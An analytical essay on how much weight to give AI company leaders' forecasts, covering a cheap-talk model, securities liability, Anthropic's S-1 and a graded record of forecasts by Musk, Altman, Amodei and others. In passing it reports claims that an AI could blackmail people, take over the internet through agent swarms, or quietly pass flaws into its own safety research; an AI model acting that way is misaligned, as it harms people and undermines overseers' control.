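Let t be how capable next year's model will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The leader knows t, and listeners hear a message and settle on an estimate a. The two sides then suffer these losses:

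listeners' loss = (a − t)²

leader's loss = (a − t − 0.05)²

Listeners want the right answer, and the leader wants them to end up 0.05 too high.

Even this small disagreement keeps exact reports from being credible. If listeners took every number at face value, a leader who knew that t was 0.40 would say 0.45. If they learned to subtract 0.05, he would say 0.50. Only vague messages, each covering a range of values, remain credible, because claiming the next range up would overshoot what the leader wants.

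Each range must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Listeners who hear a message guess the middle of its range. A leader whose t lies on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, so his preferred estimate, t + 0.05, must lie halfway between the two guesses. If the lower range has width w and the upper one width v, the halfway point is (v − w)/4 above the border. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives v = w + 0.2.

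Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, because w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1 gives w = 0.133. Four would need 4w + 1.2 = 1, which makes w negative. At most three messages are therefore credible:

| Message | Values of t it covers | Listeners' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Modest" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Strong" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Extraordinary" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The highest claim a leader can make is the least precise. A leader who has seen a system with an ability of 0.5 and one who has seen a system at 0.95 will both say "extraordinary", and the second has no way to show in words that his system is better. Words such as "transformative" seem to be similarly imprecise in practice, since leaders have applied them to systems of very different ability.

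Still, a biased expert's statements are informative in this model unless the bias is large. The three messages remove 81 percent of the listeners' uncertainty, measured as the variance of t. With twice the bias, there are only two messages, which remove 63 percent. Talk becomes worthless once the bias reaches 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. (The model also always has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore the leader, who then has no reason to be informative.) If the leader wants listeners' estimates to be too low, the ranges reverse and the mildest statements become the vague ones. A company that wants to seem safe may describe a small risk and a fairly large one in the same bland sentence.

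The model fits a leader's single remark about an AI system that nobody else can test. It fits AI companies less well in other ways. It assumes that listeners know the size and direction of the expert's bias, but outsiders have to guess both. It also assumes that the expert knows the truth, though Amodei and Altman can be sincerely wrong about 2028. And in the model, the expert speaks only once, while company leaders speak every week and can lose credibility.

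Reputation protects readers most when the truth comes out before the speaker collects the reward. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's co-founders agreed not to sell shares for up to 365 days after the listing. A forecast that fails in mid-2027 could therefore cost them money, but one about 2030 will be tested long after they are free to sell.

### Forecasts by managers in other industries

Listed companies often forecast their own earnings, and researchers can measure the bias in those forecasts by comparing them with actual results. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), Rogers and Stocken found that managers' self-interest affected their forecasts more when investors would have found misstatement hard to detect. Managers of companies in financial distress tended to be optimistic, while those in industries with few competitors tended to be pessimistic, which might discourage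 new rivals.

Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that bad news in managers' forecasts moved share prices by itself, but good news did so only when managers added statements that investors could later check, such as a forecast of sales. Investors evidently found bad news credible without the support that good news needed.

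Earnings forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of AI capability. The result is usually known within a year, in a unit that accountants have defined and auditors check. The forecast that "AI will write 90 percent of the code" had no agreed unit. If Rogers and Stocken's result carries over, capability forecasts should be more biased than earnings forecasts, though their data do not show by how much. The result on share prices suggests giving a forecast more weight when the company attaches something that can be checked.

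### What a false statement costs in each channel

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company has a model with some ability. The chief executive might claim this in an interview 90 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so hearing the claim should raise the outsider's estimate to 39 percent. In a document where a false claim carries a heavy penalty, the two probabilities might be 80 and 10 percent, which gives a ratio of 8 and raises the estimate to 77 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the same claim can deserve more trust in such a document than in an interview.

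| Channel | Who can catch a false statement | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Journalists and rivals, often much later | Reputation, and fraud claims if it deceives investors |
| Essay | The same people, with an exact text to quote | The same |
| System card | Anyone who can use the model | Reputation with customers, and state penalties for some statements about catastrophic risk |
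| Submission to a federal agency | Officials, who can sometimes demand records | Prosecution for a knowing falsehood |
| Registration statement | SEC staff before the sale, buyers' lawyers after it | Compensation to buyers, even if nobody meant to deceive |

A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a large company, the greater deterrent to false statements in a system card is that customers can soon test the model themselves.

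The law on registration statements is much harsher. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission without proving intent. The company has almost no defence, while directors and the banks that sell the shares must show that they investigated with reasonable care to avoid liability. If Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the 980 million shares sold. The company could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

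The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbour for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering. The safe harbour protects a forward-looking statement if meaningful warnings accompany it or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Anthropic therefore had less legal protection for the forecasts in its S-1 than it will have for those in its later reports and its leaders' later interviews.

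Even in an offering, a failed forecast is not automatically unlawful. Specific warnings can defeat a claim under an older doctrine that judges created. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. Liability for a forecast under Section 11 therefore depends mainly on whether the company had the evidence it implied it had.

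It also protects only buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case against the software company Slack. Someone who bought in Anthropic's offering can do this easily, but someone who bought on the exchange may not be able to, because existing holders' shares trade there too. The Tech Portal reports that holders can sell about 3.6 billion of those shares before the main restrictions end.

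### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. During the offering, it declined to answer a Los Angeles Times columnist's questions, citing quiet-period rules that limit what a company may say. For some weeks, it could make claims in the filing, where false statements carry the most liability, but was partly restricted from making them in places where they carry less. The filing is therefore a good test of whether liability changes what a company claims.

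Claims about profit do seem to change when a company has to put them in a filing. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, accused the company of feeding the press stories of profitability that it would never put in writing. He was partly wrong, because the amended filing reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. But for the third quarter, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of 11 percent for the adjusted operating margin, while the filing shows a loss of $567 million, a margin of about −3 percent. Both figures can be accurate, because the adjusted one leaves out certain costs. The difference amounts to about $2.4 billion for the quarter.

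Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the estimate was probably too low. If the count starts in 2026, this averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of last year's world output. Calling the estimate probably too low lets readers imagine a far larger figure that Anthropic would not have to defend.

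The warnings about extinction got the most attention. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks, against Anthropic's 93, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The law encourages them, because a company may have to pay heavily for omitting a warning but rarely for including an unnecessary one. A careful lawyer would therefore want the warning about existential risks in the filing whether Amodei put the risk at 1 percent or 25 percent.

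Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given numbers in public. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, counting the breakdown of social systems and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his range for AI destroying humanity as 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic's IPO filing is vaguer about who holds this view, which is odd given that its chief executive has stated it publicly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as writing that people have raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it.

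Mowshowitz concludes that the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. This is plausible, and the cheap-talk model predicts it for a speaker who wants to seem safe. But the wording shows little about whether Amodei has changed his mind. If the company stated a probability, a plaintiff could ask what it was based on, and there is no good answer for the chance of human extinction.

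Anthropic was more specific about self-improving AI. In the original filing, it wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that they might pass on flaws that would be hard to find. In the November amendment, it added that it might soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy, which UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes as sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. It said it had not found any current model to be past the threshold but was still evaluating the data. It also did not expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

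This goes further than Anthropic's conditional statement about 2027 in *When AI builds itself*, but it is a boast as well as a warning. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan in the filing, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. 凤凰网 notes the sceptics' point that an S-1 promotes a company as well as disclosing facts about it.

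"May soon" gives neither a date nor a probability, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a lawsuit over the forecast would be difficult to win. A lawsuit would be much easier to win if the company had invented internal measurements or kept real ones from buyers. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had found a security flaw. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic has internal data pointing towards the threshold and that it did miss earlier accelerations. But the filing is only moderately better than an interview as evidence of whether Anthropic will cross the threshold soon.

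Dario Amodei went further in an essay on the pace of AI progress than Anthropic did in statements that carried legal liability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Moran quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time well. Boston 25 News reports that he also warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet.

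The corresponding passage in the S-1 has no such deadline. Anthropic wrote that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" and that this could harm its business. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Amodei dropped that condition on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. In a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduced, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems to be confident they were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Buyers had already paid for their shares on the terms in the prospectus. Anthropic will have to give something up to keep the promise only if it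 holds back a model while a competitor releases one, and outsiders will be able to see whether it does.

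## The record of capability forecasts

A leader's forecasts should carry less weight if their past forecasts were often wrong. Few people track these records, however, and leaders rarely track their own.

Most of the wording in the table below comes from two collections. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, gathers AI predictions every year and grades those that have fallen due. Longterm Wiki's *Elon Musk* lists Musk's forecasts, with outcomes up to January 2026. Both collections are second-hand and shorten some quotations, so anyone relying on a speaker's exact words should check the recording.

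| Speaker and date | Words | Deadline | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015, interview | "Complete autonomy" for cars in "approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Not achieved by January 2026 | Too early |
| Musk, April 2019, investor event | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | About 32 in January 2026 | Too early |
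| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false, in jessicata's grading | Too early |
| Musk, July 2024 | "Grok 3 end of year" | End of 2024 | Released 17 February 2025 | Too early by seven weeks |
| Altman, January 2025, essay | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Agents at work, mainly on code | Unclear |
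| Zuckerberg, January 2025, podcast | "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | "Probably" 2025 | No agreed test | Probably too early |
| Amodei, March 2025, talk | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Too early |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025, podcast | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | April to October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
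| Musk, 2025, on superintelligence | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open | |
| Altman, September 2025, interview | "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | 2030 | Open | |
| Altman, October 2025, livestream | "plausible" that OpenAI will have an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | None |
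| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | Open | |
| Hassabis, 2025, on AI that invents major scientific hypotheses | "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open | |
| Hassabis, 2025 | "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI" | About 2035 | Open | |

Six of these fourteen forecasts have a reasonably clear result. Five were too early, and OpenAI says it met the sixth. Four of the five misses are Musk's, so the table is much better evidence about him than about AI leaders in general.

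### Musk's moving dates

Musk has predicted self-driving cars within a year or two almost every year since 2014. In December 2020 he was "100% confident" that Tesla would reach Level 5 the next year, which means a car that can drive itself anywhere with no human help. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that accused him of misleading investors about self-driving, ruling that his statements were "corporate puffery", or boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The judge was discounting Musk's forecasts much as a listener in the cheap-talk model would. The next month Musk conceded that his self-driving predictions had been "overly optimistic in the past". Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors.

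His dates for AGI have moved in the same way. According to Longterm Wiki, he said in December 2024 that he expected AGI in 2025, and in December 2025 that he expected it in 2026, so the expected date was no closer a year later. Legg, by contrast, has for more than a decade given a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, so the period his forecast covers has shrunk to three years. He may well be wrong, but because he has kept the date fixed, his forecast can be tested against what happens.

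### Agents, engineers and jobs

Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He didn't say what such an engineer does in a day or how anyone would compare the AI with one. Coding agents improved a great deal in the last weeks of 2025, so a generous judge might say his forecast was only slightly early.

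Zuckerberg was less confident by the summer of 2026. Paul and Rozen, in *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, reported from a recording of a staff meeting on 2 July. He told employees that over at least the last four months the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. The remark is credible because he was admitting a disappointment to his own staff. It is less clear whether he meant AI agents in general, as Paul and Rozen write, or Meta's, as The Next Web writes. By that month the best models had reached the top of METR's scale for software tasks, so the shortfall may have been largely Meta's own. The remark also concerns expectations for 2026, so it can't be used to judge the forecast of January 2025.

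Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that in 2025 the first agents "may" join the workforce "and materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote "may", the forecast would not have been wrong even if neither happened. Coding agents did fulfil the first part, which was easy to fulfil. Materially changing companies' output was much harder, and there is little evidence that agents did this for companies in general that year.

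Sam Altman has admitted an error about jobs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports an interview he gave to a banking conference in Sydney in May. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about technology since they launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He said he had underestimated how much people care about dealing with other people. For example, after trying an AI for his own messages, he had gone back to answering some of them himself.

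Altman's admission that he was wrong deserves some weight, but he had little to lose by making it, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and voters prefer to hear that their jobs are safe. He had attached no number or date to his earlier expectation, so nobody can work out how wrong he was. He also called himself "roughly right" on technology without listing the forecasts he had in mind. Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years still has several years to run, and Altman's change of mind doesn't settle it.

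Hassabis usually gives later dates than Musk or Amodei. None of his forecasts in the table has reached its date, so it is too early to call him the better forecaster. A forecast with a later date is more likely to come true, but it also takes longer to test.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is the only forecast in the table that a company says it has met. Altman announced the forecast in a livestream in late October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman called both "internal goals", said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and added, "We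 may totally fail at this goal".

Altman's statement was a goal with a date, and "plausible" could mean a 30 percent or a 70 percent chance. Missing the goal would not have shown that his forecast was wrong, so OpenAI's success is only weak evidence of his foresight.

OpenAI described the intern in three ways over a little more than ten months. At the launch, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki presented it as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using massive computation. He later told MIT Technology Review that users could give it tasks that "would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. When OpenAI announced success on 6 September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of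 which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The last definition is stricter than Pachocki's in one way, because a skilled researcher gets more done in a few days than an average person would. It is looser in two others, because the tasks must be well defined and a human may direct the work. None of the three definitions includes a success rate, so taken literally they cover both a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task and one that nearly always does.

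OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to that total as one that finds the answer, so the figure doesn't mean that each human has gained three extra researchers, though Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing than in 2025.

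The agents' success rate is closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with agents and estimate how long each task would have taken a human. Where it could establish the outcome, success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed a human to intervene at least once.

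That figure counts only successful tasks, so agents finished alone less often than it suggests. If they succeeded at a hypothetical 60 percent of such tasks, they finished fewer than 30 of every 100 unaided, because more than half of the successes needed help. These tasks also lasted at most one working day, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably needed help more often on the longer ones.

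The announcement could still be true. A human intern who needed one correction in a day's work would be doing well, and OpenAI's definition included human direction. OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. But the finding shows that the intern is far from the automated researcher planned for March 2028, which *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes as completing large research projects independently.

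### When a forecaster grades itself

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The objection is fair, though nobody else could have assessed whether the goal was met, because the sessions and the unreleased models were inside OpenAI.

The value of such a grade depends on how often the company would have announced success even if the system had fallen short. Suppose OpenAI would have done so 95 percent of the time if the system truly met the definition, and 60 percent of the time if it fell a little short. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which would raise a reader's confidence that the system met the definition from 50 percent to 61 percent. The 60 percent is a guess, but the true figure can't be very low, because the definition has no pass mark.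 OpenAI did publish the figure on interventions, which weakens its case, and called its measurements preliminary. A company that wanted only to impress would have left both out, so they make the rest of the data more credible, though they don't make up for the missing pass mark.

Other forecasters have graded their own predictions as wrong. In 2023, jessicata predicted that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025, and she graded herself wrong because reasoning models had solved it. She could do this easily because she had published the exact puzzle. Amodei's forecast about code had no such fixed test, so he could still say it had come true within his own company.

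OpenAI still has time to set a better test for the AI researcher it forecasts for March 2028. It could ask an outside body to choose 50 research questions in advance, state how many the system must answer without help, and let researchers from other institutions judge the papers. It could also publish how likely it thinks the system is to pass.

### The slip ratio

A forecast can miss by a week or by a decade, and the slip ratio distinguishes the two:

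slip ratio = time the event actually took / time forecast for it

A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and a ratio below 1 means it happened sooner than forecast.

Amodei's forecast about code was "three to six months", which has a midpoint of 4.5 months. Greenblatt estimates the real time at 9 to 15 months, or 2 to 3.3 times that midpoint. The upper end seems more likely, because by Anthropic's own figures Claude's share of merged code was somewhere above 80 percent after 14 months.

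| Forecast | Months forecast | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, complete autonomy (December 2015) | 24 | More than 121 | More than 5 |
| Musk, a million robotaxis (April 2019) | 20 | More than 81 | More than 4 |
| Musk, first human implant by his company Neuralink (November 2022) | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Musk, Grok 3 (July 2024) | 6 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Amodei, 90 percent of code (March 2025) | 4.5 | 9 to 15 | 2 to 3.3 |
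| OpenAI, research intern (October 2025) | 11 | 10, in its own grading | About 1 |

The first two events had not happened by January 2026, so their ratios are minimums that grow every month. Leaving them out would remove the worst forecasts from the sample. The median of the four completed ratios is about 1.8. Adding the two unfinished ones raises it to about 2.5, which can be calculated without their final values because both are certain to be above the median.

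The ratio of actual to forecast time is easy to overuse. A forecaster whose stated date is a true median should be late half the time, so one ratio above 1 doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Ratios are also unstable for short forecasts, because a two-month delay doubles the time taken on a two-month forecast but barely changes it on a five-year one. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher was 29 months away when Altman announced it. Multiplying those 29 months by 2.5 would move the date to late 2031, while using the ratio from OpenAI's own intern forecast would leave it unchanged. The first calculation relies mainly on Musk's record with cars and implants, and the second on a single case that OpenAI graded itself, so neither is strong evidence.

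Judging a forecast also requires knowing when it was made. In June 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented Altman's 2030 statement as possibly his boldest yet, but according to a note at the end, an earlier version of the article appeared in September 2025. The headline is also stronger than Altman's statement, which was that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people can't. A critic could say that chess programs passed that test decades ago.

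### What published lists leave out

A list of past forecasts can make a leader look less accurate than they were, because embarrassing failures usually make better stories than forecasts that come true on schedule. Suppose a leader makes 100 forecasts and half come true. If the person compiling the list notices 80 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes, the list will contain 40 failures and 10 successes, and the leader will appear to be wrong four times out of five.

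Longterm Wiki counts more than 15 clearly wrong predictions by Musk and two or three clearly correct ones. Even if the site were four times as likely to record a failure as a success, three recorded successes would stand for 12, and he would still have been wrong more often than right. But most of the failures are one forecast about cars, repeated year after year, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

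jessicata points to another kind of selection. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to make striking predictions about next year, while people who expect little change have nothing exciting to announce. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that she graded, eight expected too much of AI and one expected too little. In one, a user of X expected a score of 75 percent on a hard exam for AI models, on which the best result was about 37. One of the two others was partly right. The only fully correct prediction came from a sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said that no system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

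All such counts are unreliable because the samples are small. In the table of leaders' forecasts, one of the six with clear results came true on time. If the six were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from below 1 percent to 64 percent. They aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Five of the fourteen forecasts are still open, and it would be a mistake to count them as failures because they sound extravagant, or as successes because recent progress has been fast. The deadline for Musk's forecast of superintelligence is 31 December 2026, and the deadline for Hassabis's forecast on disease is about nine years later.

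### Errors of pessimism

Experts who publish AI research have made large errors in the other direction. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace with what happened. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. On the milestones Alexander could judge by 2023, the median predicted date was too early for six and too late for six, so there was no consistent bias.

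Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different people, and this time the experts did badly. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast, and none came on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. AI had reached three of these milestones before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the experts expected such a win in 2027.

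ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey ended and reached five of the milestones. The experts had expected these five to take four to ten years. Dividing three months by those forecasts gives slip ratios of about 0.06 for four years and 0.025 for ten. As ratios, these errors are larger than any of Musk's known errors.

Alexander suspects that many experts picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of calculating a date. They may have said five years for something moderately difficult, and given the same number whenever anyone asked. Doing this consistently would have moved their dates by six years between the two surveys. The median movement was three years, halfway between that and keeping the original dates. Musk's dates for AGI moved a full year later in the year from December 2024, though his usual number of years is much smaller. Always giving the same number makes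 a forecaster too optimistic while progress is slow and too pessimistic when it speeds up.

### Outsiders over the same period

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of forecasting other subjects. Both groups forecast AI performance on three benchmarks of language and mathematics, and whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2025, the institute found that the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI. When AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, the experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

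A younger and more enthusiastic group did much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mainly followers of its newsletter and X account, to forecast AI developments that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The last column of the table below divides the actual gain by the gain in the median forecast, so a figure above 1 means the forecasters underestimated the gain.

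| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
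| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were very accurate, with a median ratio of 1.1. The revenue forecasts were off partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. But Epoch AI estimates that even a forecaster who had the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

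The group did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Its median probabilities of an increase were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The group's logarithmic scores add up to −3.1 bits, slightly worse than the −3 it would have scored by answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to rank forecasters, and OpenAI set the ratings itself.

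*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Early in 2026 its authors graded the part that covered 2025. They found that the quantities they had forecast were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a slip ratio of about 1.5. For example, they had forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was still 80.9 percent. They were too optimistic, but by less than Amodei was about code, and they had published numbers so anyone could check.

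These groups answered different questions over different periods, so we can't rank them strictly against the company leaders. Still, the people who forecast test scores from recent trends did well in 2025, while the leaders' worst misses concern products and work in the real world. There, a system also has to be reliable, and people have to change how they do things. Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Altman's assessment of his own record and Musk's experience with cars both fit this view. Revenue is the main evidence against it. Customers paid AI companies nearly twice as much as a group of unusual enthusiasts had expected, although payment shows only that customers expected the systems to be useful.

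## Testing a long-range forecast before its date

OpenAI has forecast an automated AI researcher for March 2028, and Hassabis hopes all disease will be cured in about 2035. Governments, investors and students have to decide how seriously to take such forecasts long before those dates. Outsiders can test a forecast early by assuming it will come true, working out what would have to be true at earlier dates, and checking as those dates pass. A house buyer can test a builder's promise in the same way. If the house is due in March, the roof needs to be on by about November, so a buyer who finds no walls in November can already doubt the builder.

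An early milestone helps test a long-range forecast only if believers and sceptics should give it different chances of happening. Suppose the believers' view implies a 70 percent chance that a milestone happens by June, and the sceptics' view implies 10 percent. A reader starts out thinking the two views equally likely. If June passes without the milestone, the reader should give the believers' view a 25 percent chance of being right, because a miss had a 30 percent chance under the believers' view and a 90 percent chance under the sceptics', a ratio of one to three. If the milestone happens, that figure should be 88 percent.

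Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is a good example of one that can be tested early. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worked backwards from the forecast to the milestones that would have to come first, nearly all of which were still in the future.

### One forecast in three wordings

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave the date in one sentence and then set timing aside. Anthropic (2025) gave a similar date in its advice to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national AI plan. Anthropic then stated the forecast much more firmly in a blog post summarizing the advice.

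| Where | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | A possibility; he adds that it could take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission, 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | A possibility |
| Anthropic's blog post, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | More likely than not |

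Powerful AI could arrive in 2035 without proving either of the first two wrong. The third is a forecast. Anthropic credits it to Amodei's essay, but the essay does not contain it. The submission also states firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt takes this to imply a probability of perhaps 80 percent by then, which is compatible with a probability of only 25 percent by early 2027.

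Semafor changed the claim further by reporting that Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the following year. A company could have such a system for months without selling it.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent. That is a reasonable compromise between "could" and "we expect", but Anthropic didn't give that number itself.

### A version that can fail

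Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic gave the government a slightly weaker definition, which left out the number of copies and their speed and required only abilities "matching or exceeding" a prize winner's.

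Two people could disagree about whether the same system was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Greenblatt therefore asked what work such a system could take over. He thought it should be able to do AI research and development with almost no human help, at least as fast as people do it. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

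He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, so this deadline allows two extra months. The test on AI research matters most because the forecast clearly implies it, and because employees of AI companies, at least, should be able to tell whether people still need to do their jobs.

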